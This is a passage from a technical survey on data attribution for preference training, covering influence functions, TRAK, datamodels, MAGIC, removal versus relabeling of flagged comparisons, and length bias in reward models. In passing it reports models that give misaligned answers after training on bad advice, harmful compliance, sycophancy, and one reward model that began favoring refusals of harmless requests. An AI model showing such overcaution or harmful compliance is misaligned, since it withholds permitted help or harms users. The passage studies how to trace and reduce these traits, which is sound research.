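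A cluster can also resemble a trait without being its main cause. Removing the cluster associated with benchmark recognition left the trait at 28%, no lower than before. In the two pairs the paper prints from this cluster, both responses name the right dataset, and the chosen one only adds a justification. Preferring the justification seems unlikely to teach a model to recognize benchmarks.

Removing the fan fiction cluster, about 0.3% of Dolci, didn't help either. The score was 3.91, compared with 3.87 for ordinary DPO, and a keyword filter did only slightly better. The researchers then searched the SFT data and found a much larger cluster of the same genre. They suggest that the model had already learned to write these stories during SFT, and that other DPO pairs, perhaps ones rewarding fan fiction in general, then strengthened the tendency. Removing the genre from both stages and retraining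 would test this, but they don't report doing so.

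## How well do attribution scores predict what retraining does?

An attribution score predicts what retraining would do, so retraining is the direct way to check it. Many of the studies above checked something easier, such as whether high scores identify planted errors. A method can pass that test and still predict the effects of retraining badly, because an error that is easy to find may have little effect on the trait.

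### Three retraining tests

Leave-one-out retraining applies the definition of cause literally, and attribution methods are meant to match its results. But retraining this way is infeasible for large models, as explained earlier.

Removal curves test groups instead. Researchers remove the highest-scoring 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, retrain each time, and plot the trait against the share removed. They also need a curve for random removal, because having less data can change a trait by itself and make a useless ranking seem to work. In Rosser and Lee's experiment with risky financial advice, removing a random half of the examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers by about 5 points.

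The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed as a common yardstick, tests all the scores at once. Let $\tau_i$ be the estimated contribution of pair $i$ to a measured quantity $f$. The prediction $g$ for a training set $S'$ is the sum of the scores of the pairs in it. Researchers draw $m$ random subsets, train on each, and compare the measured values with the predictions:

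$$g(S') = \sum_{i\in S'}\tau_i, \qquad \text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)\big],\ \big[g(S_1),\dots,g(S_m)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. An LDS of 1 means that the predicted ranking of the retrained models exactly matches the actual one, and 0 is the score expected by chance. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each to average out variation from random seeds.

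The LDS does not measure whether predicted effects are the right size. Suppose we remove two of the eight length pairs in the earlier example at random. The influence function predicts that the length weight $w$ will change by −0.333 if the longer response won in both, by +0.333 if it won in one, and by +1.0 if it won in neither. Refitting changes $w$ by −0.405 in the first case and +0.511 in the second. In the third, the longer response wins in every remaining pair, so $w$ grows without limit. The LDS is still 1 because the predictions are in the right order.

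Someone tracing a trait wants to drop only the pairs that push toward it, but random subsets also leave out pairs that push against it. A removal curve is closer to the intended edit.

### Datamodels

Retraining can produce the scores as well as test them. This is the idea behind datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced for image classifiers. Applied to a trait, the procedure would be:

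1. Draw many random subsets of the comparisons, each containing, say, half of them.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the trait $T$.
3. Describe each subset $S_j$ by a list of ones and zeros, $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$, that records which pairs were present.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the trait from this list. Each pair's coefficient is its score.
5. Check the predictions on subsets that the regression hasn't seen.

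The regression minimizes

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\beta_0+\beta^\top\mathbf{1}_{S_j}-T(S_j)\big)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1.$$

The last term pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, on the assumption that the outcome depends on few examples. This assumption fits a trait caused by a few examples better than one to which many examples each contribute a little.

Datamodels also handle redundancy better than leave-one-out retraining. When a model is trained on a random half of the data, a pair's near-duplicate is missing about half the time, so the pair's own effect shows up.

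Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on halves of CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images, and 1.5 million on tenths. This was feasible because training a network on half the data took about 17 seconds. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs on new subsets was above 0.99. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen using the coefficients was enough to make the classifier get the test image wrong. Relabeling just 35 had the same effect.

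Running this regression on individual pairs would take too much compute for preference training. Dutulescu and colleagues' DPO run took about 40 GPU-hours, so 300,000 runs on half the data would take about 6 million GPU-hours. With 512 clusters instead of pairs, like those of Bhalla and colleagues, and the same six runs per unknown, the regression would need about 3,000 runs, or 60,000 GPU-hours. A small model would need much less compute.

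### TRAK

TRAK replaces most of the retraining with algebra. It treats the network as a logistic regression, for which statisticians have a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example. There are five steps:

1. Approximate the trained network as linear in its weights, so that each training example is represented by a gradient.
2. Compress the gradients by random projection.
3. Apply the leave-one-out formula.
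4. Average the results over several models, each trained on a random subset.
5. Shrink the scores toward zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

Comparisons should fit this scheme well. Park and colleagues needed an extra step to turn classification with many classes into logistic regression, but the Bradley-Terry loss already is one, with the margin as its input. Write $g_i$ for the compressed gradient of pair $i$'s margin, $G$ for the matrix of all these gradients, and $g_f$ for the compressed gradient of $f$. Before steps 4 and 5, the score would be

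$$\tau_i = g_f^\top\,(G^\top G)^{-1}\,g_i\,\sigma(-m_i).$$

Among the eight pairs, removing one with a longer chosen response changes $w$ by −0.182. The full leave-one-out formula predicts −0.190, and the influence function predicts −0.167. TRAK drops two terms from the leave-one-out formula because they had little effect in Park and colleagues' tests, and this shortened version predicts −0.031. It still ranks the eight pairs in the same order, so the LDS is unaffected, but its scores no longer predict the size of the effect.

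On images and on a task of judging whether a passage answers a question, TRAK matched datamodels while using only a handful of trained models and, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) explains how TRAK can do well despite its approximations. It shows that linearizing the network and compressing the gradients can introduce errors as large as the influence itself, so the exact ranking of examples may change considerably, but highly influential examples can still be distinguished from weak ones. TRAK would therefore be accurate enough to find a few strong causes, though not to rank thousands of weak ones. The paper's main theorems assume that a model has fewer parameters than training examples, whereas language models have far more parameters than examples.

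### Unrolling the training run

Training unrolling includes what TracIn leaves out, the effect of each training step on later ones. If plain gradient descent uses pair $z$ at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, leaving it out of that step changes the final value of $f$ by roughly

$$\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_s H_s)\Big]\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t),$$

where $H_s$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $s$. For the eight pairs near their optimum, with a learning rate of 1, each later step multiplies the effect by $1-0.1875 = 0.81$. After ten steps only an eighth of it is left, but TracIn would count it in full.

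*MAGIC* (2025) computes the derivative exactly, for whatever optimizer the run used. It trains the model once, then works backward from the last step. At each step, it updates a vector that describes how a small change to the model at that point would alter $f$, and it records how much each example in the batch contributed to such a change. The same scores apply to any set of examples one might remove. The backward pass takes about 3–5 times as much computation as training the model.

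When a random 1% of the data was removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma 2B, a small language model, fine-tuned on instructions. TRAK and EK-FAC, the influence method described earlier, did no better than chance on Gemma. The test favors MAGIC, though, because every random choice in training is held fixed. TRAK and EK-FAC estimate an average over new runs, and a developer who plans to retrain wants to know that average.

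MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) points out that one pass can handle any weighted combination of queries. It presents two algorithms, MAGE and SPELL, that recover the scores for many queries from a few well-chosen combinations. Someone tracing a single trait may not need these algorithms, because the average over a query set is one such combination. One pass takes 3–5 times as much compute as training, so it would take 120–200 GPU-hours for a DPO run of 40 GPU-hours.

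Long runs are a problem for exact unrolling. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch for 30,518 steps on web text and arithmetic. The backward vector grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.17–0.22, close to chance. The LDS was 0.86–0.99 on windows of 100 steps in a larger model.

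Preference training lies between these extremes. With 260,000 pairs and batches of 128, it takes about 2,000 steps. It also starts from a trained model, and MAGIC reports that even a few hundred steps of earlier training make a run smooth enough for its method.

Many unrolling methods that need less compute assume plain gradient descent, but developers almost always train language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected the scores for AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* and compared them with the effect of dropping an example from one training step. On Llama 3.2 1B with instruction data, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.330 to 0.665 at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, but only from 0.156 to 0.276 at $6\times10^{-6}$. Smaller steps keep the error of each linear approximation small. DPO often uses learning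 rates near the lower value, so it should be one of the easier cases for attribution.

| Method | Training it needs | Data in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One run per example, repeated over seeds | Small models only |
| Datamodels | 300,000 runs on half the data, or 1.5 million on a tenth | Images |
| TRAK | A handful of runs | Images, captions, text |
| MAGIC | The equivalent of 3–5 runs per query | Images, Wikipedia text, instructions |
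| Influence functions | None beyond the original run | Many kinds, including comparisons |

Computing an LDS for any of these methods takes another 100–500 runs. Studies that apply datamodels, TRAK or exact unrolling to preference pairs are hard to find. Unrolling, at least, seems worth trying, since the computation looks manageable and the method suits short fine-tuning runs.

### Where the errors come from

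Unrolling's advantage over influence functions probably comes partly from not assuming that the loss has a single minimum or that training reached it. Lee and colleagues found that the dot product of gradients at one checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the windows where MAGIC did well. But the dot product also leaves out the Hessian, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

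The damping strength $\lambda$ is another source of error. If it is too small, noise in directions where the loss is nearly flat dominates the scores. As it increases, $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches $I/\lambda$, and the ranking approaches the one given by plain gradient similarity.

Random seeds limit what any score can predict. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. Correlations between the runs' rankings were only −0.01 to 0.09, even though each ranking predicted retraining well within its own run. So a nearly perfect explanation of one model can be useless for choosing what to remove before training the next one. Paulo and colleagues found much higher correlations between seeds, 0.75–0.85, when they fine-tuned language models on bad advice. They started from a trained model and used gradient similarity at the end of training,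 which may explain the difference. For exact unrolling, the obvious remedy is to average the scores over several seeds, which multiplies the compute needed.

Examples with unusually large gradients can rank high regardless of what they teach. Kowal and colleagues cite work on vision models in which the most influential examples were often such outliers. Cosine similarity usually helps because it ignores gradient size. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, cosine similarity found unsafe examples with an average precision of 0.567, compared with 0.371 for the dot product.

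### Effects that don't add up

Nearly all attribution methods estimate a group's effect by adding up the scores of its members. In the eight-pair example, the error this causes grows quickly with the size of the group:

| Longer-chosen pairs removed | Predicted change in $w$ | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.167 | −0.182 |
| 2 | −0.333 | −0.405 |
| 4 | −0.667 | −1.099 |

Removing four pairs leaves two on each side, and $w$ drops to zero. The estimated drop is only 61% of the actual one. Each removal leaves fewer pairs to determine $w$, so the next removal has a larger effect, but the scores are all calculated for the full dataset. The sum can also overestimate a change. For example, the scores may add up to a 12-point drop in a trait that appears in 5% of answers, which can fall by at most 5 points.

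MAGIC's scores have the same limitation. Its LDS is nearly perfect when 1% of the data is removed, but falls as that share rises to 20%. Many of the edits in this literature remove 5–20%, so the predicted sizes of their effects deserve little trust even if the ranking is good.

In Lee and colleagues' training data, the scores of worked arithmetic examples averaged close to zero because helpful and harmful ones canceled out. After eight epochs with all of these examples removed, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of random data was removed. Adding up the scores would not have predicted this result, though the experiment tested more than additivity because the deletion lasted longer than the windows used to compute the scores. It therefore makes sense to use scores to propose a group of examples and retraining to measure the group's effect, and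 to recompute the scores after a large edit.

### The case against influence functions, and the replies

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) and *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae and colleagues, 2022) both questioned the method. Li and colleagues, who developed representation gradient tracing, summarize this line of work as finding the estimates unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. MAGIC addresses part of the criticism by computing an exact derivative, which predicts the effect of small removals almost perfectly when the seed is fixed. The failures therefore came largely from the approximations and from random variation between runs. Bae and colleagues, and later Grosse and colleagues, interpret the damped score as an estimate of a local change around the current model. Under this interpretation, disagreement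 with retraining from scratch doesn't necessarily mean that the score was computed badly, but it still makes the score less useful to a developer who wants to predict what retraining will do.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) showed, according to Kowal and colleagues, that mathematically large scores can accompany negligible changes in behavior. Li and colleagues' later experiments with planted harmful data, described above, are consistent with this. Harmful examples made up 5% of the data, but on Llama 2 7B they made up only about 6% of the 100 examples that ordinary influence functions ranked highest, and less than 1% of DataInf's top 100.

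The same methods did better on DATE-LM, a benchmark for attribution methods on language models. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into about 10,000 ordinary conversations, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.01. DataInf scored 0.55–0.56 and EK-FAC 0.57–0.61 on two models with about a billion parameters. The two studies used different models and data, but a gap this large suggests that implementation details matter too.

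Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best on every task. For choosing instruction data, gradient similarity gave slightly lower scores than random selection on all three target tests, while a method based on activation similarity did as well as random selection or better. WildGuard, a model trained to recognize harmful text, beat nearly all the attribution methods at finding unsafe examples, with an average precision of 0.827.

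The gap widened when the ordinary data included polite refusals of harmful requests. WildGuard hardly changed, but LESS fell from 0.63–0.70 to 0.37–0.52 because it often flagged the refusals too. This failure might be less severe for comparisons, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt and the score therefore depends on the difference between complying and refusing rather than on the topic.

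One reply is that attribution is supposed to find what changes the model, and that a text classifier is the right tool for finding unsafe text. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained, the models became safer. They also altered names in the data so that shared words no longer revealed the answer, and attribution then beat word matching at tracing facts.

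Paulo and colleagues' study of bad career advice is a better test of that reply, because every training example was harmful and a classifier had little to separate. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers by about 5 points. Removing the least influential fifth raised it by almost 10 points, while removing the fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful raised it by only about 2. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When the researchers trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the misalignment rate generally rose with the predicted influence, from 20 points below the random baseline to 20 points above it.

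Control experiments ruled out several simpler explanations. Repeating the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant barely changed the results. Ranking the comparisons by length or training loss had little predictive value. Computing the scores from half of the test questions worked as well as using all of them.

Scores from other models worked less well. On the career data, they usually still helped, but some pairs of models had negatively correlated rankings. These results are good evidence that influence scores can predict the effects of retraining a 7-billion-parameter model. The success was modest, though, because the best removal left most of the misalignment in place and the data were SFT examples rather than preference comparisons.

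### What to ask of an attribution claim

Anyone reading that a set of comparisons caused a trait should look for the following:

- **Retraining on the edited data.** Recovering planted examples, or a list of top pairs that looks convincing, is weaker evidence.
- **Random removal of the same number of pairs, over several seeds.** Paulo and colleagues judged 440 answers per model, so sampling alone can add an error of about 2.4 points to each measured rate. The difference between two single runs then has an error of up to 3.4 points, which could easily hide or mimic a 5-point drop. Averaging 12 runs on each side reduces it to about 1 point, before counting differences between the trained models.
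- **A cheap competitor.** For length bias this could be a rule that flags every pair with a longer chosen response, and for harmful compliance a text classifier.
- **New test prompts.** If the prompts used to measure the trait also served as queries, the edit may have fixed only those prompts.
- **A match with the real training run.** The scores should come from the same model, the same training stage and, for unrolling, the same optimizer. A ranking from a smaller stand-in needs its own retraining test on the target model.
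- **The trait's size before and after, along with other abilities.** A statistically clear effect can still leave most of the trait in place, and the edit may have removed something useful, as when Wang, Donoway and Murfet's reward model began to favor refusing harmless requests.

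## Should a flagged comparison be removed, relabeled or kept?

Relabeling is the best edit when the label is wrong, and removal is safer when nobody has checked the label. Keeping the comparison is often better than either edit when the label is right or people honestly disagree about it. An attribution score alone isn't enough to tell which case applies, because a comparison can strengthen a trait whether or not its label is right.

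### How much further relabeling moves the model

Swapping the two responses turns a margin of $m$ into $-m$. The change in the pair's loss is

$$-\log\sigma(-m)+\log\sigma(m)=\log\frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(-m)}=m,$$

so relabeling adds exactly the margin to the total loss. Removal instead subtracts $-\log\sigma(m)$. The same calculation that gave the influence function then predicts

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{remove}}\approx-\frac1N H^{-1}\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\nabla m,\qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{relabel}}\approx-\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla m.$$

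Removing and relabeling a comparison move the parameters in the same direction, but relabeling moves them $1/(1-\sigma(m)) = 1+e^{m}$ times as far, where $m$ is the margin. This factor is 1.1 at a margin of −2, 2 at 0, 8.4 at 2 and about 100 at 4.6. *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) derives the same relation for ordinary two-class classifiers.

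In the eight-pair example, the six pairs with a longer chosen response each have a margin of 1.10, so relabeling one should change the length weight $w$ by −0.667, four times the change predicted for removing it. Refitting gives a change of −0.588, about three times the actual change from removal. Relabeling two of the six leaves four pairs on each side and brings $w$ to zero.

Kong, Shen and Huang also prove that relabeling harmful examples lowers the test loss more than discarding them. The proof uses a first-order approximation and assumes that the examples' effects add up. The approximation implies that if a small change helps, a larger change of the same kind helps more, but this is false once the edit overshoots. Suppose the longer response is better in five of every eight queries. All six pairs in which the longer response was chosen then have harmful scores. Relabeling one lowers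 the query loss from 0.700 to 0.662, the lowest possible value. Relabeling three instead raises it to 0.789, while removing three lowers it to 0.663.

Kong, Shen and Huang saw something similar on handwritten digits. Their 11,684 training images had no planted errors. Relabeling the 71 most harmful images lowered the test loss from 0.0245 to 0.0207, but relabeling 530 raised it to 0.0903. The quality of the scores also mattered. On a set of small photographs, relabeling lowered the loss of a suitable network from 0.774 to 0.605, but raised the loss of a weaker network, whose scores were presumably less reliable, from 1.164 to 1.263. Discarding the flagged examples left the weaker network's loss almost unchanged at 1.172.

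### How many flags have to be right

Suppose a right label is worth 1 to the model, a wrong label costs $c$, and a missing pair is worth 0. If a share $p$ of the flagged pairs have wrong labels, the average value of a flagged pair is

- $(1-p)-cp$ if the developer keeps it
- 0 if the developer removes it
- $p-c(1-p)$ if the developer relabels it.

Removing a pair is better than keeping it when $p$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$, and relabeling it is better than removing it when $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$. With $c=1$, both thresholds are 50%, so removal is never the best choice. With $c=3$, it is best to keep pairs below 25%, remove those between 25% and 75%, and relabel those above 75%. A value of $c$ above 1 seems plausible for large datasets, where most correct lessons appear in many pairs and losing one right label does little harm.

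The rule can lead to different decisions for the lists in earlier sections. Reviewers of Min and colleagues' top 100 pairs for length judged 47 labels wrong and 38 right, so relabeling the whole list is worthwhile only if $c$ is below about 1.2. GPT-4 disagreed with 84% of the labels among the 500 HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest average margins, so relabeling them all would be worthwhile for $c$ up to about 5.

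Here, $p$ is the share of flagged pairs whose labels are wrong, whether or not those pairs cause the trait. The router comparison might be correctly flagged for length bias, but its label is right, so it counts against relabeling.

### A small gain from removal

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ran one of the few direct tests of removing preference pairs by influence score. They used TL;DR, a public set of human comparisons between two summaries of the same text. To save compute, they dropped pairs in which both summaries were longer than 24 tokens, leaving about 8,500 comparisons, and discarded the original texts. The reward model therefore scored each summary without the text it summarized as input.

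In one experiment, researchers ranked the comparisons by their average influence on 100 held-out pairs, estimated with conjugate gradients, then removed the most harmful ones and retrained from the original checkpoint. Removing 10% worked best, raising test accuracy by 1.5% over training on all the comparisons.

An accuracy measured on 1,000 test pairs has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gain could easily be chance. It is also the largest of the gains measured at several removal rates. When 10% of pairs were removed, choosing them by influence score did work better than choosing them at random or by gradient similarity. With 15% removed, accuracy was still about the same as with training on all the pairs. The study therefore supports the claim that this reward model didn't need the flagged pairs, but it doesn't show that those pairs were mislabeled or that removing them improved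 the model.

Removing pairs ranked as helpful had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers deleted the 30% that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful, and to about 56% when they deleted the 30% that influence scores ranked as most helpful.

A small gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the scores were bad, either. In the earlier example of 200 pairs with 70 random errors, the fitted model still ranked every pair correctly, so removing all 70 errors would not have raised its accuracy.

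Zhang and colleagues report larger gains with a different selection rule. They trained on 50–64% of the data and report win rates 13.58% higher on average than with all of it. But they kept only pairs with medium scores, so their result is only weak evidence about deleting just the pairs ranked most harmful. Neither study measured a particular trait.

### Edits between keeping and relabeling

A developer can also soften a label. If the label is right with probability $q$, the pair's loss becomes $-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$. This is the original loss plus $(1-q)m$, so a soft label makes a fraction $1-q$ of the change that relabeling makes. A tie is the case $q=0.5$. For one longer-chosen pair among the eight, the options compare as follows:

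| Edit | Predicted change in $w$ | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Soften the label to 90% | −0.067 | −0.066 |
| Halve the pair's weight | −0.083 | −0.087 |
| Remove the pair | −0.167 | −0.182 |
| Treat it as a tie | −0.333 | −0.310 |
| Relabel it | −0.667 | −0.588 |

Treating the pair as a tie has a larger effect here than removing it, because the tie pulls the margin toward zero. Removal has the larger effect when the model already contradicts the label. For example, for one of the two shorter-chosen pairs, a tie should change $w$ by 0.333 and removal by 0.5.

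Softening every label equally doesn't work well. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 10–30% of UltraFeedback labels and compared each method with DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. Ordinary DPO won 40.7% of the time on average, while uniform label smoothing won 36.8%, even though it was given the true flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the flip probability vary from pair to pair, which makes more sense if some comparisons are harder to label than others.

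With their own reliability weights, Luo and colleagues got a win rate of 54.1%. At most half of the pairs flagged on the language model had flipped labels, so they chose settings that lowered the weights of suspect pairs without reversing any labels. The break-even rule leads to the same choice for any $c$ above 1.

Cho and colleagues found the reversed loss more important than the tie loss. Their method's average win rate against ordinary DPO fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without the reversed loss, and to 57.6% without the tie loss. Lowering the weight of uncertain pairs, with no other correction, gave 53.4%. But reversal may help for some reason other than fixing wrong labels. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the method's weights on a finished model, the correction applied about equally to flipped and unflipped pairs. Cho and colleagues also warn against reading the weights as an audit of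 the dataset.

### Reviewing and rewriting

Human review avoids guessing $p$, and attribution scores can make it faster. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) simulated such a review on 4,147 emails after flipping 10% of their spam labels. Checking the emails with the largest estimated influence on their own loss first repaired the dataset with fewer checks than ordering them by training loss or at random.

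Language models can do part of the review. For a trusted set of a few hundred pairs, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) relabels a pair only if three different models all judge the label wrong. Requiring unanimity protects against one model's errors, but three models that share a bias toward long answers could still make the same mistake.

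Rewriting a response takes more work but can keep what is right about a pair. In the router comparison, someone could pad the three-step answer to the length of the five-step one, so that the label would still reward completeness but not length. If the chosen response is padded, trimming it is probably better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of chosen responses affects the result more than the quality of rejected ones. Token removal, which Bhalla and colleagues tested, is an automated form of trimming.

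### Adding ties instead of editing labels

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, leave the original comparisons alone and add new ones that are ties by construction. They take a chosen response and change only a feature that shouldn't matter, such as its emojis. The original and the altered copy are equally good, so each should win half the time. If $m$ is the margin between them, the gradient of the tie loss is

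$$\nabla\ell_{\text{tie}}=\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)\,\nabla m.$$

A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent to the feature. Otherwise it pushes the margin toward zero, more strongly when the margin is larger. Adding eight length ties to the eight-pair example lowers $w$ from 1.10 to 0.51, as much as relabeling one pair does. Each tie has a weaker effect than a relabeled pair, but it doesn't teach the model that a worse answer is better.

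Many candidate ties change little, so Moya and colleagues rank them to choose which to train on. The first ranking uses an influence function to estimate how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the irrelevant features. The second favors the ties with the largest margins in either direction and needs no gradients. They prove that the second ranking is, on average, the best possible from margins alone if the model is linear in its features and the differences between tied responses follow a particular bell-shaped distribution.

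They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two tasks. In the first, the model recommended hotels, and seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, correlated positively with quality in the training data but negatively in the test data. In the second, the safe response to a prompt was always the better one. It usually had more emojis than the unsafe response in the training data but fewer in the test data.

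| 500 added ties | Hotel accuracy | Emoji accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |

With the margin ranking, 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis did better than 750 random ones. The gradient-based ranking did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. The researchers controlled the irrelevant features in both tasks, so they could build good ties easily. Shortening an answer without losing content is harder. It may be impossible to build a tie for agreement with a mistaken user, because the answer that agrees is worse.

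Developers can't easily find ties in existing data either. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that annotation guidelines typically rule out ties.

### When annotators honestly disagree

Suppose the eight length labels came from eight people who read the same two answers, and six preferred the longer one. The fitted model gives the longer answer a 75% chance of being preferred, which describes these readers accurately. If the two votes for the shorter answer were removed or relabeled, the data would look cleaner, but the model would describe the readers less accurately.

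In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual votes behind two datasets and counted the pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, excluding those where every preference was slight or a tie. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Among the contested pairs they examined by hand, verbosity was a cause of disagreement in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%. A search for length bias will therefore flag many pairs on which people want different amounts of detail.

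*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experience. Better procedures can fix the first kind, and the paper recommends recording and analyzing the second. A simple way to record it is to keep every vote. If three of four people prefer the same response, the pair gets a soft label of 75%.

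But the votes alone may not be enough. *Diverging Preferences* reports that standard reward models scored contested pairs about as decisively as agreed ones, even when trained on every vote. A model that predicts a range of rewards for each response distinguished the two kinds better, raising the AUC by 0.16. A more basic problem with the public version of HelpSteer2 is that its developers had already removed the pairs with high disagreement.

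### Other abilities and rare preferences

Stronger edits are also more likely to harm abilities unrelated to the trait. On OLMo 2, relabeling reduced harmful compliance by 78%, compared with 63% for removal, but Goodfire found a small drop in mathematics performance after relabeling and none after removal.

Rare but valid preferences are easy to lose by mistake because they can look like errors. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* builds on the similarity between mislabeled examples and correct ones that go against a dataset's dominant pattern. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at the ten training images that most pushed their model toward misclassifying one chest X-ray. Only three had flipped labels, and the harmful images included some scans with odd patterns or artifacts. A doctor would want a model to handle unusual scans, and deleting them could make the model even worse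 at it.

Standard tests can easily miss such a loss. For example, a preference for plain text for people who use screen readers might matter in only 0.5% of comparisons. A random query set of 100 pairs would have a 61% chance of containing no example of it, in which case the influence scores would not measure how much any comparison helps teach it. In a dataset the size of Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's, about 42 comparisons would teach this preference, and all of them could be among the 850 that a 10% cut removes. Only about five of 1,000 test pairs would involve it, so even if the model then got all five wrong, overall accuracy would fall by at most about half a percentage point.

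## Does editing the data reduce length bias?

Editing the comparisons can make a model's answers much shorter, but almost all the evidence comes from edits that need no attribution. Attribution-guided edits have changed how reward models treat length, but as of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured how such an edit affects the length of a fine-tuned model's answers.

### How a slight majority becomes a strong habit

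Longer responses win somewhat more often in most preference data. The chosen response is longer in 58% of the HH-RLHF test pairs that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. A reward model whose only input is length, like the one in the eight-pair example, would learn a length weight of 0.32 from such data.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies the preference. With this reward and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that starts out equally likely to write a short answer or one that is one unit longer would end up writing the longer one 96% of the time. Real reward models also respond to content, but reinforcement learning amplifies any remaining reward for length in the same way.

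Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) documented the first half of this process in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to score 4,000 responses from an SFT model, and found that scores rose strongly with length. To correct for this, they trained a second, much smaller reward model alongside it, on text so noisy that the smaller model could learn little besides length. They discarded the smaller model before reinforcement learning.

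DPO has the same problem, but it can be hard to see in the training data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained model's own answers, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*.

### Newer reward models sometimes penalize length

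Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models in *One Bias After Another*. For each school mathematics question, they collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average), and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). Padding shouldn't affect how often a reward model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when neither answer was padded, but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected.

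The direction of the bias also depends on the prompts. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, the same five models scored 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts. Three of the four newer models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.13, though some of the longer answers may have been better. It therefore makes sense to measure the bias on realistic prompts before editing the data, since removing pairs that favor longer answers would harm a model that already penalizes them.

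### Balancing the lengths

The simplest edit is length balancing, which drops pairs until the chosen response is shorter about as often as it is longer. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tried it in *A Long Way to Go*, and *Reward Bias Substitution* collects the results. On WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. Accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points on two other datasets, and on one of those the correlation barely changed.

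Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) repeated the WebGPT test in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, and accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. But the failure rate more than doubled on prompts for which annotators favored the longer response. One would expect this, because balancing ignores why the longer response won. It is as likely to drop the router comparison, in which the longer answer was more complete, as a comparison that rewards padding.

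### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons instead of dropping them. They studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. All four of their reward models had been trained on the Skywork preference dataset, so they first examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; the figure for jargon was 54.4%.

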